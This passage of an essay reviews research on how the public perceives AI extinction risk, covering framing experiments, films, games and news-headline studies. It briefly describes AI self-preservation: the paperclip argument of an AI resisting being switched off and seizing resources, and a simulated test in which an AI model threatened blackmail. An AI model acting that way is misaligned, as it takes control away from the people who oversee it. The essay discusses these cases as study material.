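This result is discouraging for people who want to explain AI risk after the public has already heard about it. An explanation of how the risk arises consists largely of factual claims, such as how engineers train AI systems. Someone who has decided that AI is harmless could accept those claims and conclude only that engineers will need better tests. But the facts Druckman and Bolsen used were much shorter than a full explanation, so their result does not show that a connected argument would do equally badly.

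Outside the laboratory, public opinion about GM food has differed widely between Europe and the United States. Scientists themselves raised the possible hazards of genetic engineering in a letter to the journal Science in 1974. Decades later, many Americans were relaxed about GM crops, while European public opinion had held back their development and use. Europe and the United States also had different regulators, farm policies and food scares, so this comparison can't show whether Europeans were more opposed because GM food was first presented to them less favorably.

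On stem cell research and human evolution, Americans with more science knowledge are more likely to express the view that goes with their religion or politics, but knowledge does not have this effect on opinions about GM food. A technology can therefore be controversial for years without becoming tied to political identity, and learning more about it does not necessarily widen political disagreement.

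### How long a frame lasts

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people messages that framed an issue in opposing ways, either together or days or weeks apart. Messages received together tended to cancel out. When the messages were separated, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

The fading of a message's effect is enough to give the last speaker an advantage. Suppose a warning raises a reader's concern by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and half of that increase fades within two weeks. If an equally strong reassurance then lowers concern by 10 points, the reader ends up 5 points less concerned than at the start. If the reader had seen both messages on the same day, they would have canceled out. Repeating the warning during those two weeks could keep its effect from fading.

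Chong and Druckman also found an exception among people who think carefully about a message as they receive it. These people hold more stable opinions and give more weight to what they heard earlier. A warning may therefore affect people for longer if they think hard about it than if they only read it. This could favour explanations of mechanisms, which take more effort to follow, but an early reassurance could also last if people think hard about it.

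According to Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), several other experiments and studies of real campaigns had also found that the most recent message usually has the most influence. They criticise the experiments because researchers decided what participants read, whereas people choose much of their reading in real life, and because the experiments often used issues that get little attention elsewhere. The pattern reversed when Druckman and colleagues let participants choose their own information about health care policy. Participants kept the opinion they had formed from the first frame and rejected later frames, much as people did when researchers repeated the first frame several times.

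The reversal makes sense if people look for articles that agree with them. A reader whose first article about a health plan stresses inequality may then choose more articles about inequality, which keeps that frame from fading. An experimenter who gives everyone the opposing article two weeks later interrupts this process.

### Later results on division

Two later works suggest that people need not end up in opposing camps. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015) returned to carbon nanotubes and added fracking, the extraction of gas and oil by forcing liquid into rock, using nationally representative American samples. Telling people in advance that others would politicise the science weakened the effect of that politicisation and made information about scientific consensus more influential. The method would be harder to apply to human extinction from AI,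 because AI scientists disagree about how likely it is.

*Updating in Parallel under Threat*, a dissertation by Georgarakis, also challenges the theory of cultural division. It reports four survey experiments on 9,110 Americans about policies on terrorism, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters, run when those threats were high. Georgarakis argues that people with different starting opinions move in the same direction when they receive the same information, a pattern called parallel updating. A gap between them can remain, but the information does not widen it.

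These results do not directly contradict the nanotechnology experiment. Kahan's participants read about benefits and risks together, so people with different values could each find something to support their side. A text that describes only a danger makes that harder. The dissertation also measured support for policies rather than how people weighed risks against benefits. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that a warning about AI will divide the public just because a short text about nanotechnology did in 2006.

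### Two predictions for AI

The research supports two rival predictions about how the first frame people hear affects their later opinion of a new risk. The frame may stick, so that people who first hear of AI as a useful tool, or as a threat, interpret later information the same way. This requires people to form a clear opinion early, and then either keep choosing sources that agree with it or hear the same frame many times. Alternatively, the first frame may fade as people hear opposing ones. This requires people to hold their first opinion loosely, not avoid the other side, and not keep hearing the original frame.

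American polls on AI give some support both to the idea that first impressions last and to the idea that they fade. Concern in Pew's polls jumped in 2023 and then levelled off, which would fit an early impression that lasted. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls dipped in late 2024, which would fit a fading effect from the warnings of spring 2023, but fading would not explain its later recovery. Neither series follows the same individuals, so neither can show whether anyone kept or lost a first impression.

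The results of the nanotechnology experiments are also hard to apply to AI because people have more direct experience with it. In 2006 few Americans knew that they had used a nanomaterial, whereas many now use ChatGPT. This experience influences their views along with any framing they read, and it continues whether or not they follow the news. Someone who gets a useful answer from a chatbot every morning has a reason to trust it that advertising could not provide.

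News coverage of AI is also heavy, so most people repeatedly hear both enthusiasm and alarm. The two should tend to cancel out when people hear them together, but people who choose outlets that favour one side may harden in their early opinions. Many people also encountered the idea of dangerous AI in films and novels long before they used AI. In 2006, researchers could still find people who had heard nothing about nanotechnology, but nobody can now recruit a comparable group of adults for AI. A participant who reads a warning in a survey may have absorbed much of its effect years earlier. In that case, a small difference between her answers and those of the comparison group would understate how much such warnings had influenced her.

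## Films, television and games about AI

The argument about unexplained warnings depends on two assumptions. The first is that people judge the risks of AI by films they saw before anyone explained the technology to them. The second is that a real warning is harder to believe when it resembles a film.

Researchers can test a film's effect by showing it to adults, though they cannot control which films those adults saw as children. In one experiment, people watched either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what humanoid robots are, and people with a clearer idea tended to be more willing to buy or use one. The results held two weeks later, by which time the effect of a short persuasive message has often faded. So a film can help people understand an unfamiliar technology, and may make them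 keener on it rather than afraid.

### The entertainment media survey

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. They used quotas to match the sample to the census on age, education and gender. To help write the questions, they first held focus groups with film students, computer science students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from films and games such as *Terminator 2*, *Her* and *Portal*.

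When asked which images came to mind for AI, 647 respondents to the survey chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. But when asked what AI can do, only 228 people (19%) ticked "take over the world", compared with 624 (51%) who ticked "replace human jobs" and 532 (44%) who ticked surveillance. So more than half of those who pictured killer robots did not tick "take over the world".

Respondents could name more than one source of information about AI, and almost as many named entertainment (560) as the news (572). Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. This is evidence against the idea that films are the main source of that belief, although people may not remember where their ideas came from.

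Nader and colleagues found stronger associations when they asked whether entertainment media portray AI realistically. Of the respondents in this comparison, 455 said yes and 175 said no. Their published counts give these percentages:

| Belief about AI | Portrayal is realistic | Portrayal is not realistic |
|---|---|---|
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
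| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

The percentages for relationships and optimism leave out people who gave a neutral answer.

The difference in belief in a takeover is the smallest in the table. Nader and colleagues describe people who found the portrayals realistic as 1.3 times more likely to believe in a takeover, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the two percentages differ by only five points. They report a p-value of 0.005, which would make a difference this large very unlikely to arise by chance. A standard chi-square test on their counts gives about 0.19, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about one time in five even if the two groups did not differ. The other four differences are too large to dismiss as chance.

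None of these associations shows that films caused the beliefs. The belief may come before the judgement of the film, since someone who already thinks that people could fall in love with an AI is likely to find *Her* realistic. Age, gender and education could also explain both answers. Younger people, men and people with more education were more open to a relationship with an AI, and the comparison did not adjust for these differences. The survey also did not establish whether people had seen a film before they first heard a factual account of AI, and the argument about warnings depends on that order.

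A majority of respondents called the AI in the series *Black Mirror* (57%) and the film *Her* (54%) realistic, but only 35% said the same of the *Terminator* films, and 49% called them unrealistic. Nader and colleagues suggest that people may learn from the portrayals they find plausible and disregard the others. If so, the *Terminator* films are unlikely to have much influence on what people believe about AI, however often people mention them.

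### The *Terminator* frame

In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and builds humanoid robots to kill the survivors. The fame of these films could help people who warn about AI, because it makes a takeover easy to imagine and therefore seem more likely (the availability heuristic). But it could also hurt them, because a warning that machines may kill everyone sounds like the plot of an old film.

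Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when the Associated Press interviewed him for a report on a poll in October 2026. "There was a movie called 'Terminator,' where the robots came back and killed everybody," he said in the version the Los Angeles Times published as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. He added that people relate to that, and that he did not know where AI would end up. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Theusch does not seem to have been mocking the danger, but one man's remark cannot show how the film affects public opinion.

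Some evidence suggests that people use such images to make sense of AI. In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev concluded from participants' written answers that killer robots and threatening computers in entertainment provide a foundation for their understanding of the technology. Fiction can also help critics of a machine that already exists. After New York's police department acquired robotic dogs in 2020, many residents thought of "Metalhead", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people. City Council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the robots, and the contract ended in April 2021.

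The opposite reaction appears in *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a focus group study about AI in health care. One participant had probably first learned of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which "represented to me that [it] is a fantasy world". This nearly fits the argument about warnings, but the speaker was describing AI in general, not a warning about it. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* raises the related concern that exaggerated fears and too many humanoid robots may lead to misinformed debate.

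In an article for Good Authority, political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe an experiment on whether language and reminders from science fiction affect opinion on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". Half the respondents answered the questions about the weapons after saying which science fiction films and series they had seen, and the other half answered them first. Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that using the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" in the question did not change support for a campaign to ban the weapons either.

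The label's association with films could have increased opposition to the weapons by making the danger easier to imagine, or reduced it by making the danger sound made up. Perhaps both happened to different people and cancelled out, as opposite reactions did in the nanotechnology experiment. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just answered questions about the films. Fiction seems to have added to this group's fear. But Young and Carpenter found the effect only among the keenest viewers, and few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words.

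The result is less informative about extinction. Autonomous weapons are a subject of treaty negotiations, so people have good reason to take them seriously whatever the label. Superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any human, does not yet exist, so people may more easily mistake a warning about it for fiction. A separate national experiment on AI in general included pictures of menacing film AIs, virtual assistants and personal robots. The pictures affected support for AI only when combined with text.

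Fiction may also affect people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe differently from their belief about how it would happen. In the films, a machine turns against humanity and fights it with armed robots. Many people could find that silly and still accept that AI might cause a catastrophe in another way. In the focus groups held by Nader and colleagues, only one participant called a doomsday scenario realistic, and that person rejected the film version. They expected an AI that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" to destroy the world by accident while optimising some product.

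Explaining how AI might cause harm could help a listener who knows only the film's version, because it replaces an implausible cause with a more plausible one. But the new explanation can also be more compelling as a story than it is reliable as a guide to risk. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an academic in the arts and humanities says that the vivid thought experiments in books on advanced AI make the subject easy to talk about, but that this does not show where the greatest risk lies.

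### *The Day After*

Viewers of a drama about nuclear war already knew the weapons were real. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about ordinary people in the Midwest during and after a nuclear attack. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million, the largest that any television film had attracted. Brandon Stoddard, the network executive behind it, wanted to show life after a nuclear war, not life in the president's bunker, so the film was mostly about the consequences of a war rather than the steps that lead to one.

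Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons held viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over, and supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that it would. According to Overpeck, the film drew many Americans into the debate but had little effect on public opinion about a freeze. Support had little room to grow, because polls had found as many as eight in ten people in favour by 1982. Most viewers also already knew about the danger, since three quarters of Americans in a late 1981 poll had expected a nuclear war within a few years.

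People's attitudes also changed in ways that questions about policy did not measure. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war became more salient, and people rated their chances of surviving one lower and had less desire to survive it. They also had a lower sense of efficacy, the belief that something can be done about a danger and that one can help do it. Yet more of them than before intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

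It is hard to say how much of this came from the film, because many of the changes also appeared among people who had not seen it. Schofield and Pavelchak think the heavily publicised controversy contributed. That is plausible, but the autumn of 1983 was also one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, and other news may have frightened people between the two surveys. Answering questions about nuclear war in the first survey may also have made people think about it more. Viewers' stronger intention to act is better evidence that the film itself had an effect, although they had chosen to watch and may already have differed from non-viewers.

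The study is still some evidence against the claim that people need a danger explained before they will respond to it. *The Day After* vividly showed people what nuclear war would do to them, with little about how one would start, and many seem to have taken it seriously. But they had been hearing about nuclear weapons for almost forty years. A film about an AI catastrophe would have to persuade many of its viewers that one is possible, which, according to the argument, requires an explanation.

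The fall in efficacy may be a more general problem for frightening films. Theusch, the truck driver, said after mentioning *The Terminator* that he could do nothing to control AI. But *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments that found no evidence that dystopian fiction reduced people's political trust or efficacy. The fiction did make people more willing to justify radical political action, particularly violence. Dystopian stories often have a hero who fights back, which might explain the difference from a film in which the survivors can do very little.

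### AI weapons in commercial games

Games may affect beliefs differently from films because the player has to act. Players expect a fair chance of beating a robot, even one that would defeat a soldier in a film. Franco and Qiao-Franco (2025), in *Can Videogames Shape Public Understandings of Weaponized Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 19 military games with this in mind. For six months they watched YouTube recordings of people commenting on the games as they played, and read fan sites, Reddit forums, developers' press releases and gaming news.

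Researchers found that many players first learn about possible military uses of AI from games such as *Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare*, in which swarms of drones attack during a war in Seoul in 2054. The games' stories present such weapons as a threat to humanity, and the developers intend these stories as warnings.

AI weapons seem less deadly when people play the games than they do in the stories. A game has to be fun to sell widely, and playing a human soldier whom an AI weapon kills within seconds is not much fun, so developers make the weapons easier to beat. Players become good at destroying them and get through scores of drones, tanks and robots. Franco and Qiao-Franco conclude that this weakens the games' warning.

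The explanation makes commercial sense, but the study did not measure what players believed before and after playing. People know that games let them win, and a player who shoots down fifty drones may not think he could do it in a real war. Players who record themselves for YouTube may also take games more seriously than the average player. The research is better evidence of how developers change AI weapons in games than of how far players are misled.

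### *Universal Paperclips*

Developers can avoid this problem if the player does not have to fight the AI. In *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that the designer Frank Lantz released in 2017, the player is the AI. The game is based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The argument behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI can be highly intelligent and still have a pointless goal. Being clever does not by itself make it care about people.
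2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, so a capable AI has a reason to seek all three.
3. People might switch the machine off, which would mean fewer paperclips. Their bodies, and everything they need to live, are also made of matter that the machine could use.
4. A capable enough AI could therefore destroy humanity without hating anyone, as a side effect of making paperclips.

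A player acts out most of these steps. She starts by clicking a button to make one paperclip at a time, then sells the clips and buys machines that make them automatically. As production grows, her human operators give her more "trust", which she spends on processors and memory. She can earn more of it by curing cancer or achieving world peace. Once she has enough trust, she can release a fleet of hypnotic drones, after which human customers no longer matter. She then turns the Earth, and later the rest of the universe, into paperclips.

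The player never needs to want to hurt people. She wants more paperclips, and the helpful actions early in the game serve that aim as well as the terrible ones later. The game therefore replaces the hostile machine of *The Terminator* with an indifferent one. It could also help a player see why good behaviour by an AI is weak evidence of good aims, since she may have cured cancer only to get more processors.

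The game leaves out a lot about real AI risk. The player gets the goal at the start, so she doesn't learn how engineers might give an AI a harmful goal by mistake, or why they might fail to notice. The story also depends on the AI being able to invent whatever it needs and people hardly resisting, but neither is explained. Someone who doubts that an AI could become so powerful would find no reason in the game to change her mind.

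It is uncertain whether playing *Universal Paperclips* changes what people believe about AI. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to play it or a similar game without an AI, then ask both groups how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### Experiments with games about poverty and refugees

Experiments on other topics give some idea of what to expect. Roussos and Dovidio (2016), in *Playing below the poverty line*, tested *SPENT*, a popular online game that an advertising agency designed to create sympathy for poor people. The player is an unemployed single parent who has to get through a month on $1,000. If the car breaks down, for instance, paying for repairs may leave too little for the rent, but a parent who takes the bus instead may be late for work and lose the job.

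In the first study, 227 American adults recruited online either played *SPENT*, watched a recording of somebody else playing it, or played an unrelated game about preparing for natural disasters. Playing *SPENT* took 11 minutes on average. Immediately afterwards, participants answered questions about their feelings, their attitudes to poor people, and government policy. These are the averages after adjusting for gender, age, income and political views:

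| Measure | Disaster game | Played *SPENT* | Watched *SPENT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy and similar feelings (1–5) | 2.48 | 2.98 | 3.49 |
| Warmth towards poor people (1–50) | 32.4 | 34.3 | 36.4 |
| Support for policies against poverty (1–6) | 4.18 | 4.44 | 4.72 |
| Belief that poverty is under a person's control (1–6) | 3.21 | 3.01 | 2.86 |

People who watched *SPENT* felt about four points (roughly 0.4 standard deviations) warmer towards poor people than the comparison group did. They also supported anti-poverty policies more and were less inclined to think poverty was under a person's control. People who played it reported more sympathy than the comparison group, but the differences on the other three measures were small enough to be due to chance.

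Roussos and Dovidio had expected this pattern for warmth and policy support. They reasoned that a player makes choices and sees the results, so she may conclude that poor people could also escape poverty by choosing well. Players did feel more in control of events than watchers did. But contrary to the prediction, their belief that poverty is controllable was no stronger than the comparison group's.

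Playing may have had an effect that the study was too small to detect. On every measure, the players' average was about halfway between those of the other two groups, as one would expect if playing worked about half as well as watching. The researchers also excluded everyone who had watched one particular recording, because it was shorter than the others and had produced less sympathy and less change in beliefs. This exclusion may make watching look more effective than it was.

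The second study gave clearer signs of the effect they feared, but it had only 47 participants, all American undergraduates. They played either *SPENT* or a game about recycling, and nobody watched a recording. On average, *SPENT* again made no difference to attitudes. But among students who started with little faith that society rewards merit, those who played *SPENT* were more likely than those who played the recycling game to blame the poor for their poverty. They also felt about 1.5 points less warm towards poor people on an 11-point scale. This result comes from only part of a small sample, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Both studies also measured attitudes straight after the game, so they cannot show whether any change lasted.

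By the same reasoning, a player who repeatedly defeats an AI in a game may come to think that people could keep control of a real one if they made the right decisions. An AI catastrophe would then seem less likely to the player, however the game's story portrayed it. Watching a recording of somebody else losing would not give the viewer the same feeling of control.

Cross, Atherton and Stiff (2025), in *A Path Out*, approach games intended to reduce prejudice against refugees through the Proteus effect, the tendency of players to behave in line with the character they control. They cite an earlier review of experiments that found a small to medium effect. Under this theory, a game's influence depends on whose part the player takes. Playing a refugee should make someone feel closer to refugees, and playing a poor single parent should increase sympathy for the poor, as it did in the first *SPENT*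 study. In *Universal Paperclips* the player takes the part of the AI, so the theory would predict that she comes to see things from the AI's point of view. That might help her understand how a harmless goal leads to disaster, but it would not necessarily make her more afraid of the AI.

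## Experiments with news headlines and wording about AI

Many people learn of warnings about AI from headlines that they read in a few seconds. Researchers have tested whether the content and wording of news texts each change people's views of AI. The experiments on content grew out of a dispute over whether warnings about extinction do harm.

### The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms

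When the risk of extinction became a common topic in 2023, critics objected that it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article that answers them. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* warned that such talk could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers from problems such as mass surveillance and disinformation. An essay in Scientific American accused companies' research reports of misdirecting regulators towards imaginary scenarios. The argument runs roughly as follows:

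1. People can attend to only a limited number of dangers at once.
2. Stories about extinction are dramatic, so they take up much of that attention.
3. Less attention therefore remains for bias in AI decisions, misinformation and job loss.
4. With less public pressure, governments and companies do less about those harms.

The third step follows only if the attention paid to extinction would otherwise have gone to AI's other harms. Someone who spends ten minutes on an article about extinction might otherwise have read about football. The article might also make her more suspicious of AI in general, so that she takes a report about a biased hiring system more seriously.

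A new danger can draw people's attention away from an old one without making them worry less about it. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but that worry about climate change did not. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about the climate among 1,858 British residents surveyed in April 2019 and June 2020. However, people had been hearing about climate change for decades, and their concern about biased algorithms may be easier to displace.

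### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three experiments in 2024 to test whether such narratives distract people from immediate harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms, and the third about benefits. A fourth group read no headlines. The texts came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

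Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact. In the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment included all three questions. The extinction headlines changed the average ratings by these amounts:

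| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
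| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some differences will look significant by chance, and the adjusted p-values allow for this. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

Six of the seven estimated effects on ratings of immediate harm are increases, although only the one in the first experiment is clearly larger than chance would produce. The ratings should have fallen if extinction stories drew attention away from present harms. Instead, reading about extinction seems to have made people think AI is more capable of harm in general.

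The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the threshold. This may be a contrast effect, in which someone who has just read about the end of humanity gives a biased hiring system a lower score for impact but still thinks it is as common and as wrong as before. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category.

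The third experiment's non-significant result does not prove that the effect is zero, but the experiment was large enough to put a rough limit on it. Its estimates and unadjusted p-values imply that the extinction headlines are unlikely to have lowered either the perceived likelihood or the perceived impact of immediate harms by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. So if five headlines do distract people from immediate harms, the effect is very small.

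In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms could include human extinction. They may have rated the impact of immediate harms so high that the scale left little room to rate existential harms higher. Or they may have given extinction a lower rating because they did not believe it would happen, even though the question told them to suppose that it did.

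A press release from the University of Zurich describes participants as much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes, but the three questions measured how participants judged the risks, not how worried they were.

### The attention of editors and legislators

These experiments bear on only one reading of the argument's third step. They show that extinction headlines do not make people judge other harms much less likely or serious when a researcher asks about them. Because the question itself reminds people of bias and misinformation, the experiments cannot show whether people would have thought of either unprompted. Outside an experiment, an extinction story could distract people from bias simply because they read it instead of a story about bias.

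The experiments also do not measure the effect of months of coverage. By 2024, warnings about extinction had been in the news for about a year. If that coverage had already made the public less concerned about bias, it would have affected all four groups equally, so comparing them would not reveal the effect.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to sort 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI by type of risk. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles, societal risks such as job loss and political manipulation in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks such as bias and invasion of privacy in 32.9%. An article could count in more than one category.

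Extinction therefore did not dominate the news about AI's harms, which makes the second step of the argument less plausible. But the researchers counted a front-page story the same as a brief item, and they could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls. The figures also do not show what editors would have published if nobody had talked about extinction.

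The evidence about legislators consists mainly of examples. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening the public would be a risky way for companies to avoid regulation, because frightened people may demand more of it.

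Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, although they accept that some trade-offs may exist. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so they are not neutral in this dispute. Their examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not whether those politicians did less than they would have otherwise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals, which leaves open the effects on funding and regulators.

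### Headlines as bare warnings

A headline with a sentence or two beneath it has little room to explain how AI could cause extinction, so the extinction group read something close to a bare warning. It still rated AI's capability to cause existential harm higher than the group that read nothing, which suggests that people don't dismiss such warnings entirely. The difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third, about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. An average rise of 0.25 could mean that one person in four gave a rating one point higher and everyone else's rating stayed the same.

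This is limited evidence against the strong version of the claim about unexplained warnings. On the ten-point version of the question, the rise was only about 3% of the scale's range and could easily be due to chance. Participants who have just read five headlines about catastrophe can also guess what the researchers are studying, and some may adjust their answers to match.

The wording of the capability question is also a problem, because a reader could agree that AI is capable of ending humanity and still think it will never happen. The claim is about whether people believe a warning, so how likely they think extinction is within ten years would be a better test, but the published article gives no estimate of how the headlines affected this. The experiments also had no group that read an explanation. Explaining the mechanism might have raised the ratings by much more than a quarter of a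 point, or by no more than the headlines did.

### Human-like descriptions of AI

News about AI often uses anthropomorphic language, attributing human abilities to software by saying, for example, that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides". Critics say this makes people overestimate AI. It could also affect how people respond to warnings, because saying that an AI "wants" to survive, rather than describing it as software that a company operates, makes it sound more like a character in *The Terminator*.

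Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms affects how people see it. They chose three articles about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and three about recommendation systems, which select films on Netflix or products on Amazon. They edited each set into two packets of seven or eight pages with the same facts. The human-like version described AI as acting the way a person would, as in "AI is crafting content". The plain version described AI as a tool that people use, as in "AI is being used to produce content". A fifth packet, called Doomsday, contained unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks from AI.

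Between January and May 2026, 900 Americans without training in computer science each read one randomly assigned packet. The researchers kept the 815 who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Participants gave their views before and after reading on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. These are the average changes on three of the measures, all with five-point scales:

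| Packet | Agreement that humans may lose control | Confidence in safety testing | Positive view of AI's impact on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Doomsday | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

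The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit an effect of wording with how well they fit no effect. With both technologies combined, the data fit no effect more than three times as well on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will teach as well as human teachers, was inconclusive. For language models alone, the result for loss of control, the outcome closest to extinction risk, was also inconclusive. The sample may have been too small to detect very slight effects.

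The statements about losing control were mild before the reading, such as that AI systems can influence opinions, and stronger afterwards, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. The falls in the first column therefore do not mean that reading reassured people about losing control. Comparing packets is still fair, because readers of different packets answered the same questions. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points among those who read about language models and 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. Each group had more than 300 people, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

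The topic of a packet therefore seems to have mattered more than its wording. One of the articles on language models explained that nobody fully understands how they work, a point García Martínez also makes early in her briefings to lawmakers. That may have made loss of control seem more plausible. But one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, so some readers may simply have been agreeing with what they had just read. Language models may also seem more dangerous to people than software that recommends films.

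The Doomsday packet had the clearest effect. Its readers answered the same question before and after reading, and became less positive about AI's impact on society by 0.40 points. Readers of the other four packets became slightly more positive, so answering the question twice does not explain the fall. The Doomsday packet combined an account of how an AI might seek power, an article about the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fears, and a simulated test in which an AI model threatened blackmail, so it is unclear which part changed people's minds.

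Hou and colleagues also tested whether readers picked up the wording. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. The data strongly favoured no difference between the two versions of the packets on language models, and were inconclusive for the packets on recommendation systems. Readers of the Doomsday packet used more human-like phrases afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but its Bayes factor of 2.67 is below their own threshold of 3 for even moderate evidence. The second picture also differed from the first, which may have affected the descriptions.

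Almost nine in ten participants had used a chatbot, and people who already talk about chatbots as if they were human may not notice when an article does so, or change their habits when an article avoids it. The experiment also left the Doomsday excerpts unchanged, so it did not vary the wording of a warning. A warning about extinction might be more believable without human-like language, or it might be less vivid and so easier to ignore.

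### Paid readers and immediate answers

Both teams recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, and they excluded people who failed the comprehension test, which left the more careful readers. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much a single text affects people who are free to skip it.

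Participants also read and answered questions in a single session, and neither team reported asking them again later, so the rise of about a quarter of a point after the extinction headlines may soon have faded. But even a slight effect of human-like wording might build up in people who read it every day. To test these possibilities, researchers would have to vary what people read over several months and keep asking them the same questions.

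## Climate change: explaining the mechanism or citing the experts

The headline experiments did not show whether an explanation persuades people more than a bare warning. Research on climate change is more helpful. Some researchers have taught people how greenhouse gases warm the planet and measured whether they became more convinced. Others have told people only that nearly all climate scientists agree, which is close to a bare warning.

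### Belief without understanding

*Climate Change Conceptual Change* (Ranney and Clark, 2016) surveyed 270 San Diego park visitors and community college students. When asked how global warming works, only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat in the atmosphere, and 3% named the greenhouse effect. Nobody correctly mentioned that the gases absorb light. Almost three quarters wrongly said that damage to the ozone layer was a major cause.

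Yet 80% accepted that global warming was happening, and 77% that humans were a significant cause. So most of them believed scientists' main conclusion without being able to explain it, which counts against the claim that people dismiss a danger until somebody explains it. However, they had been hearing about climate change for many years, and people can accept that the planet is warming without thinking it dangerous.

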